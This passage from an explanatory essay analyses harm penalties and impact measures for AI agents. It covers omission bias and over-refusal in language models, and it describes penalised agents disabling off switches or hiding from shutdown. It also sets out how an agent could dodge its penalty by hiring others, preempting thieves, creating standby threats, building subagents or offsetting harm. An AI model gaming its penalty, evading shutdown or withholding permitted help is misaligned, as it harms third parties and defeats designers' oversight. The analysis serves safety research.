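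One way to resist the argument is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee, as the philosopher James Lenman does. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability can separate the effects we may ignore from those we may not. Even if someone may disregard a certain small chance that pressing a button will kill one person, they should reconsider if they learn that it has the same chance of killing a million.

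*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that the argument uses too loose an idea of causation: a schoolteacher did not cause the birth of a former pupil's child, even if the child would not exist without the teacher. That reply would not help an agent with a counterfactual harm penalty, because the formula compares outcomes and ignores how the action led to them. MacAskill and Mogensen also doubt that long and obscure causal chains excuse anyone. They describe a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. Pressing a button on the box will leave a person in the front row dead, and whoever presses it has clearly done harm.

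Another objection relies on the comparative account of harm, on which the penalty is based. An action cannot make someone worse off if they would not have existed without it, so an action that changes who is born may harm fewer people than it seems to. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the new people also affect others who would have existed anyway. They expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone an action affects also owes their existence to it.

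Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes a narrower principle. If an action does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The principle would permit a drive to the supermarket, which is as likely to help any given stranger as to hurt them. MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar idea with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that cannot brake for a pedestrian if running him over would save more people on board. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong, even though everyone in town may be safer with it.

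Unruh's principle would remove the agent's reluctance to use treatment 2. When nobody knows who is allergic, the drug lowers every patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%, so a penalty based on the principle would be zero. But the penalty would also be zero for treatment 1, which kills nobody, so the agent would lose its reason to prefer that drug along with its reluctance to use treatment 2.

The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) considers another restriction, which it credits to David O'Brien. Under the doctrine of double effect, the special objection applies only to harm that someone intends or uses as a means, which excludes the distant effects of a shopping trip. The post concedes that this may permit too much. Many people want a moral rule that forbids driving over one person on the way to rescue five, but the driver does not intend that death either.

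Keeping still also may not always count as merely allowing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a man whom an earthquake throws on top of someone else. If he stays where he is, the other person suffocates, and it seems wrong to say that he merely let her die. They are not fully confident that their argument recommends immobility. They consider such cases unusual, but they are normal for an agent already in control of a moving car.

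Their preferred solution is to act for the benefit of the long-term future, for instance by working to prevent human extinction. The expected gain can then be large enough to outweigh the unforeseeable harms. This solution permits only actions that serve that aim, a restriction they acknowledge is extremely demanding.

### Inaction in language models

Large language models often advise people against acting, though not because of an explicit harm penalty. Psychologists call a preference for harmful inaction over equally or less harmful action omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models have a stronger omission bias than people. In their first study, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models usually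 endorsed inaction. They replicated this result in a second study with 490 participants.

The second study also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. The second answer contradicts the first because it recommends acting. A preference for the word "no" can therefore look like a preference for inaction if a test uses only one wording.

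A test can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for one of the outcomes by presenting each dilemma twice and reversing what happens if the agent does nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 such pairs in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The question in the first version is whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and in the second it is whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second, which counts as omission bias in this test.

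Across eight models, the share of pairs with this pattern ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Larger models in the same family had lower rates. The rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. The dilemmas make the problem look more common than it is, because Lee and colleagues chose cases on which different moral theories disagree. The average rate was about 30% on these cases and about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The test also cannot distinguish omission bias from a general tendency to answer "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions of every pair.

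An agent with an explicit harm penalty can show the same pattern if its default is whatever happens when it does nothing. Suppose that changing one outcome to another has an expected benefit of b and an expected harm of h. Reversing the change then has a benefit of h and a harm of b. The agent makes the first change only if b > (1 + λ)h, and reverses it only if h > (1 + λ)b. If neither condition holds, it keeps whichever outcome is the default.

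With λ = 4, for example, the agent will not start treatment 2, but it also will not cancel it if a doctor has already ordered it. A patient's chance of survival is 50% or 80%, depending on who made the last decision before the agent took over. Lee and colleagues give a similar example of a model that would let scheduled surgery proceed but would not schedule the same operation itself.

The similarity does not show that the models have learned a harm penalty. A penalised agent decides by comparing the benefit b with the harm h. Because b and h cannot each be larger than the other, it can never act in both versions of a dilemma. Gemini 2.0 Flash acted in both versions in 22.7% of pairs. Lee and colleagues also found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, but that lower rates sometimes came with more cases of the opposite error, acting in both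 versions.

The bias in chatbots may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the final study by Cheung and colleagues found the bias in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without that training or in Centaur, a related model trained on data from psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one family of models and does not identify which part of the training was responsible.

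### A penalty for agents that help each other

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to testing an explicit penalty. The study put two language-model agents in a shared code repository, where each had its own task and could edit only its own files. One agent, the requester, needed a change to a file that belonged to the other, the owner. The reviewer who was supposed to handle such changes was unavailable, but the owner could still make the change as a favour, without review. In "trap" tasks, the obvious edit broke an absent team's software, while a more careful edit gave the requester what it needed and broke nothing.

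Choudhury and colleagues tested a harm penalty on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna in 200 trap tasks. They told both agents that they earned 10 points for each test their own work passed and lost 10 for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. Owners completed favours in 70.5% of tasks with the penalty, compared with 77.5% without it. The share of those favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%.

Two other groups of agents lost no points but received automatic reports about the damage from the previous task. The raw reports listed the failed tests and the files responsible. The causal reports also identified the exact edit that caused the failures, by checking whether the tests passed when only that edit was undone. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks.

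| Condition | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | No favour | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 68 | 87 | 45 | 155 |
| Harm penalty | 34 | 107 | 59 | 141 |
| Raw reports | 42 | 123 | 35 | 166 |
| Causal reports | 36 | 138 | 26 | 167 |

The penalty halved harmful favours. Owners helped less often, but they completed 20 more harmless favours, so much of the improvement came from safer help. In one matched pair of tasks, the owner without the penalty changed a limit for every service that used it, while the owner with the penalty added a separate setting for the requester. Causal reports reduced harmful favours almost as much as the penalty did, and owners helped more often than before.

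The penalty also discouraged some help that would have been safe. In one task, an owner working without the penalty extended how long one service kept its logs, which harmed nobody. With the penalty, the owner said it did not object to the same change but did not make it, and the requester kept asking the absent reviewer. Choudhury and colleagues give this as one of several examples and do not report how often it happened.

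The experiment differs from the formula in several ways. The agents read about the penalty in their instructions and saw a record of their losses after each task, but they were not trained on it. The penalty applied to both agents whenever a test failed, whoever was responsible. Every trap task had a safe solution, so the agents were like a doctor who can still prescribe treatment 1. Choudhury and colleagues define a "conflicting" opportunity, in which every possible favour would harm someone, but they do not test one. Testing one would show whether the agents also withhold help that does much more good than harm.

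### When to accept inaction

Some inaction is worth accepting, because an agent's estimates may be wrong. If an agent with a harm penalty estimates the harm correctly, it can overestimate the benefit by a factor of up to 1 + λ (four when λ = 3) and still do more good than harm whenever it acts. The agent loses more by keeping this margin when its estimates are good. The margin grows if the agent also assumes the worst harm that its data allow.

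*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people often rely on biases that serve them well, so one criterion for deciding whether to remove a bias from a model is how well the bias works in practice. By that criterion, a preference for inaction is more useful in some settings than in others, depending largely on who will act if the agent does not.

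Choudhury and colleagues instructed agents in the code repository to make only the changes their own tasks required, which ruled out favours. Owners did none, and requesters completed none of their tasks. In a separate experiment with the reviewer available throughout, owners again did no favours, but requesters passed 93% of their tests, compared with 54% when the reviewer was absent. Refusal did little harm when someone else could make the change safely. Patients who need treatment 2 have no such alternative, and an agent that withholds it at λ = 4 leaves 40 in every 100 patients to die of a disease the drug would have cured.

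## Harm done through others, or that others would have done

An agent's refusal to help may matter little if other people can help instead. But if other people are willing to do harm, the agent can pay one of them to do it, or do it itself when someone else would have done it anyway. Whether a harm penalty discourages either of these depends on how the formula treats other people's reactions to the agent.

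### One robbery, two arrangements

Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he keeps his golf clubs and 0 if he loses them. In the delegation case, the agent pays Eve to rob Bob, which she would not otherwise do. In the preemption case, which comes from *Counterfactual Harm*, the agent robs Bob itself, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later if the agent had not. The delegation case is an invented counterpart.

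Write A = 1 if the agent acts, E = 1 if Eve robs Bob, and B = 1 if Bob keeps his clubs. Two equations describe each case:

- Delegation: E = A, and B = 1 − E.
- Preemption: E = 1 − A, and B = 1 only if A and E are both 0.

The default is A = 0. In both cases the agent acts and Bob loses his clubs.

Richens and colleagues' harm formula for single decisions measures total harm. It replaces the agent's action with the default and lets everything that depends on the action change, including what Eve does. They also define a path-specific version, in which the analyst chooses which causal paths to count. A variable at the end of a blocked path responds to the agent's actual action, while the rest of the model responds to the default. The formula then compares utilities as before.

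Direct harm is the path-specific harm that counts only the action's own effect on the person. In the two robberies, the analyst blocks the path from the agent to Eve, so in the counterfactual Eve still does what she actually did. Likewise, if a badly designed medical trial gives extra care to untreated patients, the analyst can isolate the drug's own effect by blocking the path through that care.

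The table adds the definition by Beckers and colleagues, with a default utility of 1 because Bob can expect to keep his clubs.

| Measure | Delegation | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 1: without the payment, Eve leaves Bob alone | 0: if the agent holds back, Eve robs Bob |
| Direct harm | 0: Eve robs Bob with or without the payment | 1: Eve still does nothing, so Bob keeps his clubs |
| Harm as Beckers and colleagues define it | 1: Bob would have kept his clubs but for the payment | 1: Bob keeps his clubs if the agent holds back and Eve still does nothing |

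Only the definition based on actual causes counts both robberies. This supports Vaskov and colleagues' suggestion that settings with several agents may require parts of that definition.

Beckers and colleagues describe a preemption case in which an autonomous military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp. One of two neighbouring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone tries to protect the refugees but bombs their camp by mistake. They would have died in the rebel attack anyway, so the total harm is zero, yet it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

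Whether preemption counts as harm depends on how the designer sets the default utility. Beckers and colleagues note that in a fixed situation one could set it to the utility of the default action. If the agent does nothing in the preemption case, Eve robs Bob and his utility is 0. Bob's utility can never fall below a default of 0, so the measured harm is zero. Preemption counts as harm only if the default utility reflects what Bob is entitled to, regardless of what Eve has planned.

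### Hiring a thief and keeping one in reserve

The incentives in this part follow from the definitions, not from experiments. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 for getting the clubs, and Eve charges 0.1 to steal them for it. The agent's score is its reward minus λ times the measured harm. It can also leave Bob alone and score zero.

If nobody else threatens Bob and the penalty uses direct harm, robbing him scores 0.5 − λ and hiring Eve to rob him scores 0.4. The agent robs Bob itself when λ is below 0.1 and hires Eve when λ is higher, so Bob loses his clubs whatever the value of λ.

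Total harm removes this incentive, because hiring Eve then scores only 0.4 − λ. But if Eve is certain to rob Bob unless the agent does so first, the agent can rob him and score 0.5 at any λ. If she would have robbed him with probability p, the expected harm is 1 − p, and the agent robs Bob when λ(1 − p) is less than 0.5. With λ = 1, this happens when p is above 50%, and with λ = 100, when p is above 99.5%. A larger λ therefore protects Bob in more of the cases where Eve might not have robbed him, but an agent can still gain by robbing victims who are almost sure to suffer the same loss anyway.

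The agent may also have a reason to leave Eve at large. Suppose it can report her to the police, with no loss to itself from doing so, before it decides whether to rob Bob, and the penalty uses a stepwise default that compares only immediate outcomes. Robbing Bob has a harm of 1 if Eve is in custody and zero if the agent hasn't reported her. For any λ above 0.5, the robbery is therefore profitable only if the agent doesn't report Eve.

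If Eve has no interest in Bob, the agent can create the threat by paying her 0.1 to stand by and rob him only if the agent doesn't. The payment has no immediate effect on Bob. When the agent then robs him, the measured harm is zero because Eve would otherwise have done it, and the agent scores 0.4.

Placing the default differently prevents this. If the default runs once from the start, it doesn't include the payment to Eve, so Bob keeps his clubs in the comparison and the robbery has a harm of 1. If the default restarts at every step but the penalty counts what would happen later if the agent did nothing further, the payment itself has a harm of 1, because it leads Eve to rob Bob. Neither placement helps if Eve was planning the robbery before the agent became involved.

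Two copies of an agent could also act as each other's backup. If each would rob Bob whenever the other did not, the total harm is zero for whichever copy robs him. A designer could prevent this by applying the default to all copies at once, so that the outcome is compared with a world in which no copy robs Bob.

A designer might penalise the larger of total and direct harm. This works for both robberies in the table, but fails if the agent hires Eve while a third thief, Mallory, is ready to rob Bob if Eve does not. Total harm is zero because Mallory would have taken the clubs if the agent had not paid Eve. Direct harm is zero because the analyst holds fixed what Eve and Mallory did, so Eve robs Bob with or without the payment. The harm is still 1 under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, because Bob keeps his clubs if the analyst removes the payment and holds fixed only that Mallory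 did nothing.

A path-specific measure could give the same answer by blocking the path from Eve to Mallory and leaving the path from the agent to Eve open. But the designer would have to anticipate this arrangement to know which path to block.

### Choosing which paths to count

Richens and colleagues want different measures of harm for different cases, and they illustrate why with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal it all. Alice, another thief, steals $1 from him first, after which Eve can no longer rob him. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice cannot stop her, but she can shoot Bob first so that he dies painlessly.

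In both stories, Bob's best outcome has a value of 2, the outcome Alice brings about has a value of 1, and the one Eve intended has a value of 0. Total harm is zero, because without Alice's action Bob would have ended up with 0. Direct harm is 1, because Bob would have had 2 if neither Alice nor Eve had acted against him. Richens and colleagues think Alice harms Bob when she robs him, so they use direct harm for the theft. They use total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent what Eve would have done.

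Neither model includes Alice's motive as a variable. A penalty calculated from these models with one fixed set of paths must treat the theft and the mercy killing alike. Adding motives to the objective would require a further measure, since the agent can take the same action with either motive.

Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which paths to count gives the modeller too much freedom to obtain whatever result seems right, and ask for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers routinely specify these paths when they measure treatment effects. They add that Beckers and colleagues' own definition also needs an input, its default utility.

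The default utility also affects the result in Alice's two stories. If it is 2, the definition by Beckers and colleagues gives a harm of 1 for both the theft and the shooting. Their strict harm excludes both, because Bob would have been worse off if Alice had done nothing. To count the theft but not the shooting, the modeller can set the default to 2 for the theft and 1 for the shooting, where Bob could no longer expect to survive. Both approaches therefore require someone to decide, case by case, what Bob could reasonably expect or which of Alice's effects matter.

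### Two attacks at the same moment

All three measures fail when two agents act at once and either could have done the harm alone. Suppose the agent and Eve each send enough traffic to crash Bob's website, at the same moment and independently. If the agent had held back, Eve's traffic would still have crashed the site, so total harm is zero. Direct harm is also zero, because Eve was not responding to the agent, so blocking the path from the agent to her changes nothing.

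Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the site still crashes if the agent's attack is removed and Eve's is held fixed. The two attacks together are an actual cause of the crash, because the site would not have crashed if neither had happened. The agent's attack is "part of a cause". The harm formula gives 1 for the joint attack and 0 for the agent's attack.

An agent that is about to attack Bob's website before Eve does can lower its measured harm by waiting. If its traffic crashes the site before Eve's arrives, this counts as preemption and the harm is 1. If it attacks at the same moment as Eve, the harm is zero, even though the site still goes down.

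The gap also affects what two agents learn when both have the penalty. Suppose each earns 0.5 for taking part in a successful attack, and λ is above 0.5. If one agent holds back, the other would score 0.5 − λ by attacking, which is below zero, so it does better to hold back too. If one attacks, the other scores 0.5 by attacking and zero by holding back. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to attack, and each scores higher when both attack.

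A designer could instead penalize every agent that is part of a cause of the harm, or use a measure of contributive responsibility, which considers each agent's contribution to a joint outcome. Choudhury and colleagues used a simpler rule in their code repository, where both agents lost points for every failed test. This rule also discourages delegation, because an agent that asks for a harmful change loses as much as the one that makes it. But it penalizes an agent even for damage in which it played no part.

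### People who only failed to help

The definition by Beckers and colleagues does best on the robberies because it lets the analyst hold almost any fact fixed. Richens and colleagues compare this to measuring path-specific harm for every possible set of paths and taking the largest result. They argue that the definition also attributes harm to people who did none.

In the main example, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer had a duty to help if he could, but nothing he did would have saved the soldier. Total harm is zero even if the default is to attempt the rescue. Direct harm is also zero, because the second sharpshooter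 still fires.

The officer's decision is nevertheless an actual cause of the death. If the officer had attempted the rescue and the first sharpshooter had still not fired, the second sharpshooter would not have fired either and the soldier would have lived. With a default utility of 1 for survival, the officer's harm is 1. This comparison assumes that the first sharpshooter does not fire during the rescue, although the rescue would have made him fire.

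The example becomes more troubling when the definition is used as a penalty. If the officer attempts the rescue, the first sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer's only alternative is to stay on the bank, and then the soldier drowns even if neither sharpshooter fires. No fact the analyst could hold fixed would let the soldier live in that case, so the attempt has a harm of zero. Suppose an agent in the officer's place loses c by swimming. Staying scores −λ and swimming scores −c, so the agent swims whenever λ exceeds c, even though the soldier dies either way. Richens and colleagues do not discuss this incentive, but it meets the definition of dodging, because the agent lowers its measured harm without helping anyone.

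Strict harm does not solve the problem, because the soldier would have died either way and so would have been no worse off if the officer had attempted the rescue. Beckers and colleagues also require the analyst to hold fixed either all of an outcome or none of it. This rule would help if the sharpshooters' decisions were part of the outcome. But in their own examples they hold intermediate events fixed, such as whether the self-driving car hits the stationary vehicle, and a sharpshooter's decision to fire seems no different.

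Beckers and colleagues accept a similar result in another example, where someone must choose which of two children lives and which dies. If the analyst holds fixed that the chosen child lives and switches the choice, both children live. Choosing either child is therefore strictly harmful, though no available choice could have saved both. Penalizing this harm would do less damage than in the soldier case. If losing one child lowers utility from 1 to 0.5, either choice has a harm of 0.5, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer either child.

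Richens and colleagues also extend the golf club example. Alice decides not to give Bob her clubs, which she has every right to keep. She does not know that Eve plans to rob him, or that Eve would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Eve robs Bob. Most people would say that Eve harmed him and that Alice only failed to benefit him.

Suppose Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if she does not and he has no clubs, and 1 if she does not and he has the clubs. The natural default utility is 0.5, since he can expect not to be robbed but cannot expect a present. If Alice had given him the clubs, his utility would have been 1. Under the definition, Alice therefore causes harm of min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5, the same amount as Eve, who robbed him. If Alice's default is instead to keep the clubs, both the total harm and the direct harm she causes are zero.

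In the simpler case without a robber, Beckers and colleagues set the default to the other person's utility without the clubs, which avoids blaming the owner for keeping them.

Lowering the default in the same way does not work once Eve appears. A default utility of 0 would bring Alice's measured harm to zero, but it would do the same for Eve, because Bob's utility cannot fall below 0. This is a problem even for a designer who only needs to train Alice, since Alice could then rob Bob herself and her measured harm would still be zero.

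Whether an agent in Alice's position should face a penalty depends on what the designer wants it to do. If it gives Bob the clubs to avoid the penalty, Bob is better off, unlike the soldier. But a capable agent could prevent many wrongs by other people, and a penalty for each one it fails to prevent would give it a strong reason to watch and restrict them. It might lose less reward by locking Eve up than by giving away the clubs, unless the penalty also covers harm to Eve.

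### Other people's reactions

Designers of side-effect penalties must also choose whether to count other people's reactions. Suppose an agent reopens a closed bridge, and some of the drivers who use it crash. If the penalty includes everything people do in response to the agent, the agent has a reason to keep the bridge closed or control who may drive. If the penalty excludes people's reactions, the agent can persuade a driver to ram a locked gate without being penalized for the damage.

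Direct harm has the same weakness when it blocks every path through another person's decision. A passing remark, a bribe and a threat all influence Eve by changing what she decides, so they all have a direct harm of zero. A designer who wants to count the threat but not the remark must judge which influences leave people responsible for their own choices, and the equations for who robs whom do not contain that information.

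Whether the penalty counts other people's reactions also depends on the default. With a stepwise default and no simulation of the future, the penalty leaves out a person's later reaction, just as it leaves out the vase that breaks at the end of the conveyor belt. With a default that runs once from the start, the penalty counts the reaction when it happens, but also counts harmful choices that people make freely in circumstances the agent has changed.

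### Building an accomplice

An agent that can build machines can use one, instead of a person, to do its work. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* looks at how an agent could escape a side-effect penalty by building a subagent, another machine that pursues the agent's goal. Armstrong published an illustrated version of the argument in February 2020.

The post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that an agent can use a subagent to avoid a penalty measured against a stepwise default of doing nothing. After building the subagent, the agent does nothing for the rest of the task. Its behaviour then matches the default, so the penalty is zero, at least in a world without randomness. The subagent can pursue the original goal in any way that leaves the agent free to keep doing nothing.

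The agent might still incur a penalty during the few steps it takes to build the subagent. The argument holds only if that penalty is smaller than the reward the agent would lose by avoiding penalized actions for the rest of the task. This seems likely if the penalty seriously restricts what the agent can do.

A commenter on the post objected that the stepwise default is supposed to simulate the future. If it does, the agent is penalized for the subagent's later effects as soon as it creates the subagent, provided that the penalty measures something the subagent will affect. The commenter suggested that the penalty include the goal of reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. The world would stay in that state if the agent did nothing, so almost anything a subagent did would trigger the penalty.

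Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. He added that a penalty for building a subagent prevents it only if it exceeds the penalty the agent would incur by doing the task itself, and that a subagent can control its effects precisely enough to keep the penalty low. The commenter answered that the designer only has to recognise the starting state, which is much easier than recognising a subagent, but agreed that the relative size of the penalties matters.

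The same exchange contains a reason why building a subagent might reduce an agent's penalties. On a winding road, a driver has to keep turning the wheel to avoid a crash. A stepwise default that simulates the future can penalise every turn, because doing nothing would have led to a different outcome each time. If the agent builds a subagent to drive and then does nothing, it avoids these repeated penalties. From then on, the comparison works like a default that runs once from the moment the agent built the subagent. The commenter considered the winding road a general problem with simulating inaction, which designers would have to fix even if subagents were impossible.

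A default that runs once from the start of the task gives more protection if the penalty measures the state of the world. One such proposal, twenty billion questions, compares the expected values of a huge number of variables with their values under the default. According to the post, creating a subagent doesn't change this penalty because the subagent's effects count in the same way as the agent's own. Penalties that measure the agent's own abilities remain vulnerable. In Armstrong's example, the agent may neither press a red button nor gain the ability to teleport, because teleporting would make the button easier to reach. A subagent may not press the button either, but it may gain the ability to teleport.

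A harm penalty measures what happens to the affected person, so when it uses total harm, it has the same advantage as the "twenty billion questions" impact measure. Suppose the agent builds a machine at one step and does nothing at the next, while the machine steals Bob's clubs. If the default runs once from the start, the agent is penalized for a harm of 1 when Bob loses the clubs. If the default restarts at every step and plays out the future, the agent is penalized when it builds the machine. Only a stepwise default that compares immediate outcomes gives a total harm of zero. These results follow from the definitions and assume that the model predicts what the machine will do.

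With direct harm, the result depends on whether the model represents the machine as a tool or as another agent. A timer that empties Bob's bank account at midnight is a tool, so its effects count as the agent's own. If the model represents the machine as another agent, like Eve, direct harm is zero for every placement of the default. A designer who uses direct harm therefore has to distinguish tools from subagents, which Armstrong doubts anyone can do in general, and an agent that writes its own software can build both kinds of machine.

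## Offsetting harm with compensating benefits

If a penalty only compares how well off a victim ends up with how well off he would otherwise have been, an agent can rob him and avoid the penalty by relying on someone else to cover the loss.

### A theft that someone else repays

In an example from *Counterfactual Harm*, Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals K dollars. His colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him K dollars, so he has $1 again. If Bob's utility is the money he has, the total harm Alice causes is zero, because without the theft Eve would have given him nothing and he would still have $1. The direct harm is K, because calculating it involves blocking the path from Alice to Eve. Eve then gives Bob K dollars even in the counterfactual where Alice doesn't steal, which leaves him with 1 + K dollars.

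Richens and colleagues think K is the right answer because one person's kindness should not by default cancel another's wrongdoing. Punishing Alice and rewarding Eve in proportion to what each did also requires a separate figure for each of them.

The definition by Beckers and colleagues, which uses a default utility d, has trouble with this case. Bob expects to have $1, so the obvious value of d is 1. He ends up with $1, so under this definition he is not harmed. To get a harm of K, the designer has to set d to at least 1 + K, which requires knowing the size of the theft in advance and claiming that Bob could expect more money than he started with.

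A higher d also causes a problem that Richens and colleagues do not mention. Suppose Alice steals $5, d is 6, and Eve could have given Bob $10 instead of $5. The larger gift would have left him with $6, so the harm Eve causes is min(6, 6) − 1 = 5. By this measure, Eve's gift of $5 harms Bob as much as Alice's theft.

In the original example, Eve acts on her own initiative. If the agent can prompt her to act, it can steal without penalty. As an invented example, suppose the agent's reward is the money it gains, and its penalty is λ times the total harm to Bob. Stealing $5 scores 5 − 5λ, so the agent leaves Bob alone when λ exceeds 1. But if it can send Eve a message that costs 0.1 and moves her to repay Bob, stealing the money and sending the message scores 4.9 at any λ. The message removes the penalty but only shifts the $5 loss from Bob to Eve, so the two of them together are no better off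 than if the agent had stolen the money without sending it.

Including Eve in the penalty prevents this. She would have kept her money if the agent had not robbed Bob, so the total harm to her is 5. Direct harm assigns the same 5 to Bob instead. But the agent can still look for someone outside the designer's model who will repay Bob, such as a bank that refunds fraud victims. As with victims whom someone else would probably have robbed anyway, a large λ only restricts the agent to robbing people who are almost certain to get their money back.

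### Which losses can cancel

The harm formula takes the maximum of zero and the person's loss compared with the default. Gains can offset losses if the designer adds them together before taking the maximum, but not if the designer takes the maximum for each one separately and then adds the results.

Harms and benefits to the same person always cancel, because the formula uses a single number for that person's utility. If a drug lowers a patient's utility by 3 through hearing loss and raises it by 3 through pain relief, its harm is zero. This is deliberate, since harm under the comparative account depends on whether someone is worse off "on balance". A household robot can therefore break a vase worth 5 to Bob, leave him a present worth 5, and cause no measured harm. Bob had no say in the exchange, and whether it was fair to him depends on how accurately the utility function compares vases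 with presents.

A designer could prevent this by measuring losses of health, money and privacy separately. But every side effect of a useful treatment would then count as harm, however much the treatment helped the same patient. The agent would offer an operation only if the benefit to the patient exceeded 1 + λ times the damage from the scar, the pain and the weeks in bed.

Gains and losses to different people cancel only if the designer adds up their utilities before calculating harm. Suppose an agent moves $5 from Bob to Carol. The harm is zero if the designer calculates it from their combined wealth, but 5 if the designer calculates it for each person and then adds the results. An agent that earned a fee of 0.1 for each transfer would make the transfer at any λ under the combined measure, but only at λ below 0.02 under the per-person measure.

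Richens and colleagues define harm for one person at a time, whom they call the user. In their example of the two treatments, they take the maximum for each possible patient before averaging over patients. Saving 40 in every 100 patients with treatment 2 therefore raises the expected utility but does not reduce the harm counted for the 10 who die and would have recovered untreated.

If the designer instead defines utility as the number of survivors on a ward of 100 typical patients, treatment 2 raises it from 50 to 80 and the harm is zero. Treatments 1 and 2 then tie at every λ, even though the penalty was meant to separate them. A designer could do this by accident, because the harm-averse Bellman equation calculates harm from the reward. If the reward adds up the welfare of everyone the agent affects, one patient's gain cancels another's loss.

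Whether a later benefit cancels an earlier harm depends on where the default starts and when the comparison takes place. Suppose Bob has $10, his utility each month is his balance, and the agent steals $5 in the first of three months. It either returns the money in the second month or keeps it. If the default is to do nothing, the definitions give the undiscounted harm over the three months shown in the table.

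| Comparison with the default | Harm if the agent repays Bob | Harm if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Once from the start, final month only | 0 | 5 |
| Once from the start, every month | 5 | 15 |
| Every step, immediate outcome | 5 | 5 |
| Every step, future played out | 15 | 15 |

If the agent repays Bob without interest, the theft cancels completely only when final balances are compared. A comparison of Bob's total utility over the three months could also cancel it if the agent repaid him with interest. Returning $7.50 in the second month would give him balances of 5, 12.5 and 12.5, which add up to 30, the same as three months at 10. When the default runs once from the start and the comparison is monthly, repayment stops further harm from accumulating but does not erase the month Bob spent without his money.

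With a stepwise default, repayment does not change the penalty. By the second month, the default starts from a state where Bob has already lost the money, so returning it counts as a benefit, and the formula does not subtract benefits from earlier harm.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

A harm penalty is one-sided. It applies when people end up worse off than under the default and ignores improvements. Many side-effect penalties are two-sided, so the agent loses reward for any departure from the default, good or bad. Krakovna and colleagues put both kinds into one formula in 2018:

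Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the default state, and each Vₓ is one measure of what is possible from a state, with weight wₓ. For example, Vₓ may be how easily the agent can reach a particular state x. A one-sided penalty uses f(d) = max(d, 0), and a two-sided penalty uses f(d) = |d|.

A two-sided penalty can give an agent an incentive to undo a good result. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. If the default is to do nothing from the start, the vase is broken in the default state from the moment it would have fallen. The actual vase is intact, so the agent is penalized for the difference at every later step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, and it keeps the reward it has already earned.

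A one-sided harm penalty gives the agent no reason to break the vase after rescuing it. The owner is better off with the vase intact, so the measured harm is zero before and after the rescue, and breaking the vase would not lower it.

Two-sided penalties have an advantage of their own, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, explain with a robot that is about to be shut down. If it hides in the factory, it can achieve more than it could if it were switched off. A one-sided penalty on lost abilities would ignore this increase, whereas a two-sided penalty discourages the robot from hiding. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise the agent in proportion to

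Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to pursue the i-th of a set of additional goals. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support their reasoning. With a default that ran once from the start, agents with one-sided penalties on lost options disabled an off switch, and agents with two-sided penalties did not. But the experimenters warn that a two-sided penalty can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

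### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the vase case in a gridworld, a simulated grid in which an agent moves from square to square. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Each run lasted 20 steps, and there was no penalty for movement. A separate performance score, which the agent could not see, was 1 if it moved the vase to safety and left it there, and 0 if it put the vase back. Each agent trained for 10,000 runs, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions.

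Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.98. All the penalties also did well with a stepwise default, or with the starting state as the default. With a default of doing nothing from the start, the result depended on what the penalty measured:

| Measure | Sides | Do distant states count as harder to reach? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of reaching the default state | – | Yes | Put the vase back |
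| Difficulty of reaching the default state | – | No | Left it safe |
| Relative reachability | One | Yes | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability | One | No | Left it safe |
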